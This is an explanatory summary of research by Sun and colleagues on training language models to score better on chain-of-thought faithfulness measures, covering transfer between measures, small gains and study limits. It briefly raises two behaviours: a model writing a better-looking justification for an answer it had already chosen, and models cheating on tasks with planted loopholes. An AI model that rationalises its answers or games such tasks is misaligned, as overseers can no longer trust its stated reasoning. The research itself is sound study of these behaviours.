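Scores improved in more than the roughly half of cases expected by chance, so there is some real transfer. Parametric training was more consistent, improving the scores for shortened reasoning and filler text in every case that Sun and colleagues counted. Transfer was weaker among the four text changes, even though they seem to test the same thing. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes worsened its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its reasoning may also react to changes that don't affect the meaning.

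The improvements were small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training across all measures, most of which run from −1 to 1. Accuracy rose in every case on one set of questions and stayed about the same on average on the other.

Sun and colleagues examined the text and found that many of the gains shared by several contextual measures came from better agreement between reasoning and answer. Before training, for example, one model argued that a spa trip might not improve health, then chose it as a good way to do so. After training, its reasoning supported the choice. This agreement makes the text easier to follow, but a model could also produce it by writing a better justification for an answer it had already chosen.

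Sun and colleagues used neither reinforcement learning nor a combined reward, so their results may not carry over directly to training that uses both. They also left out hint tests, because the scores depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. No measure of faithfulness can be checked against a known right answer, so even perfect agreement between the measures could result from a shared fault. Tasks with planted loopholes, like those of Yan and Hewitt, avoid part of this difficulty because a program can check whether the model cheated without relying on its stated reasoning.
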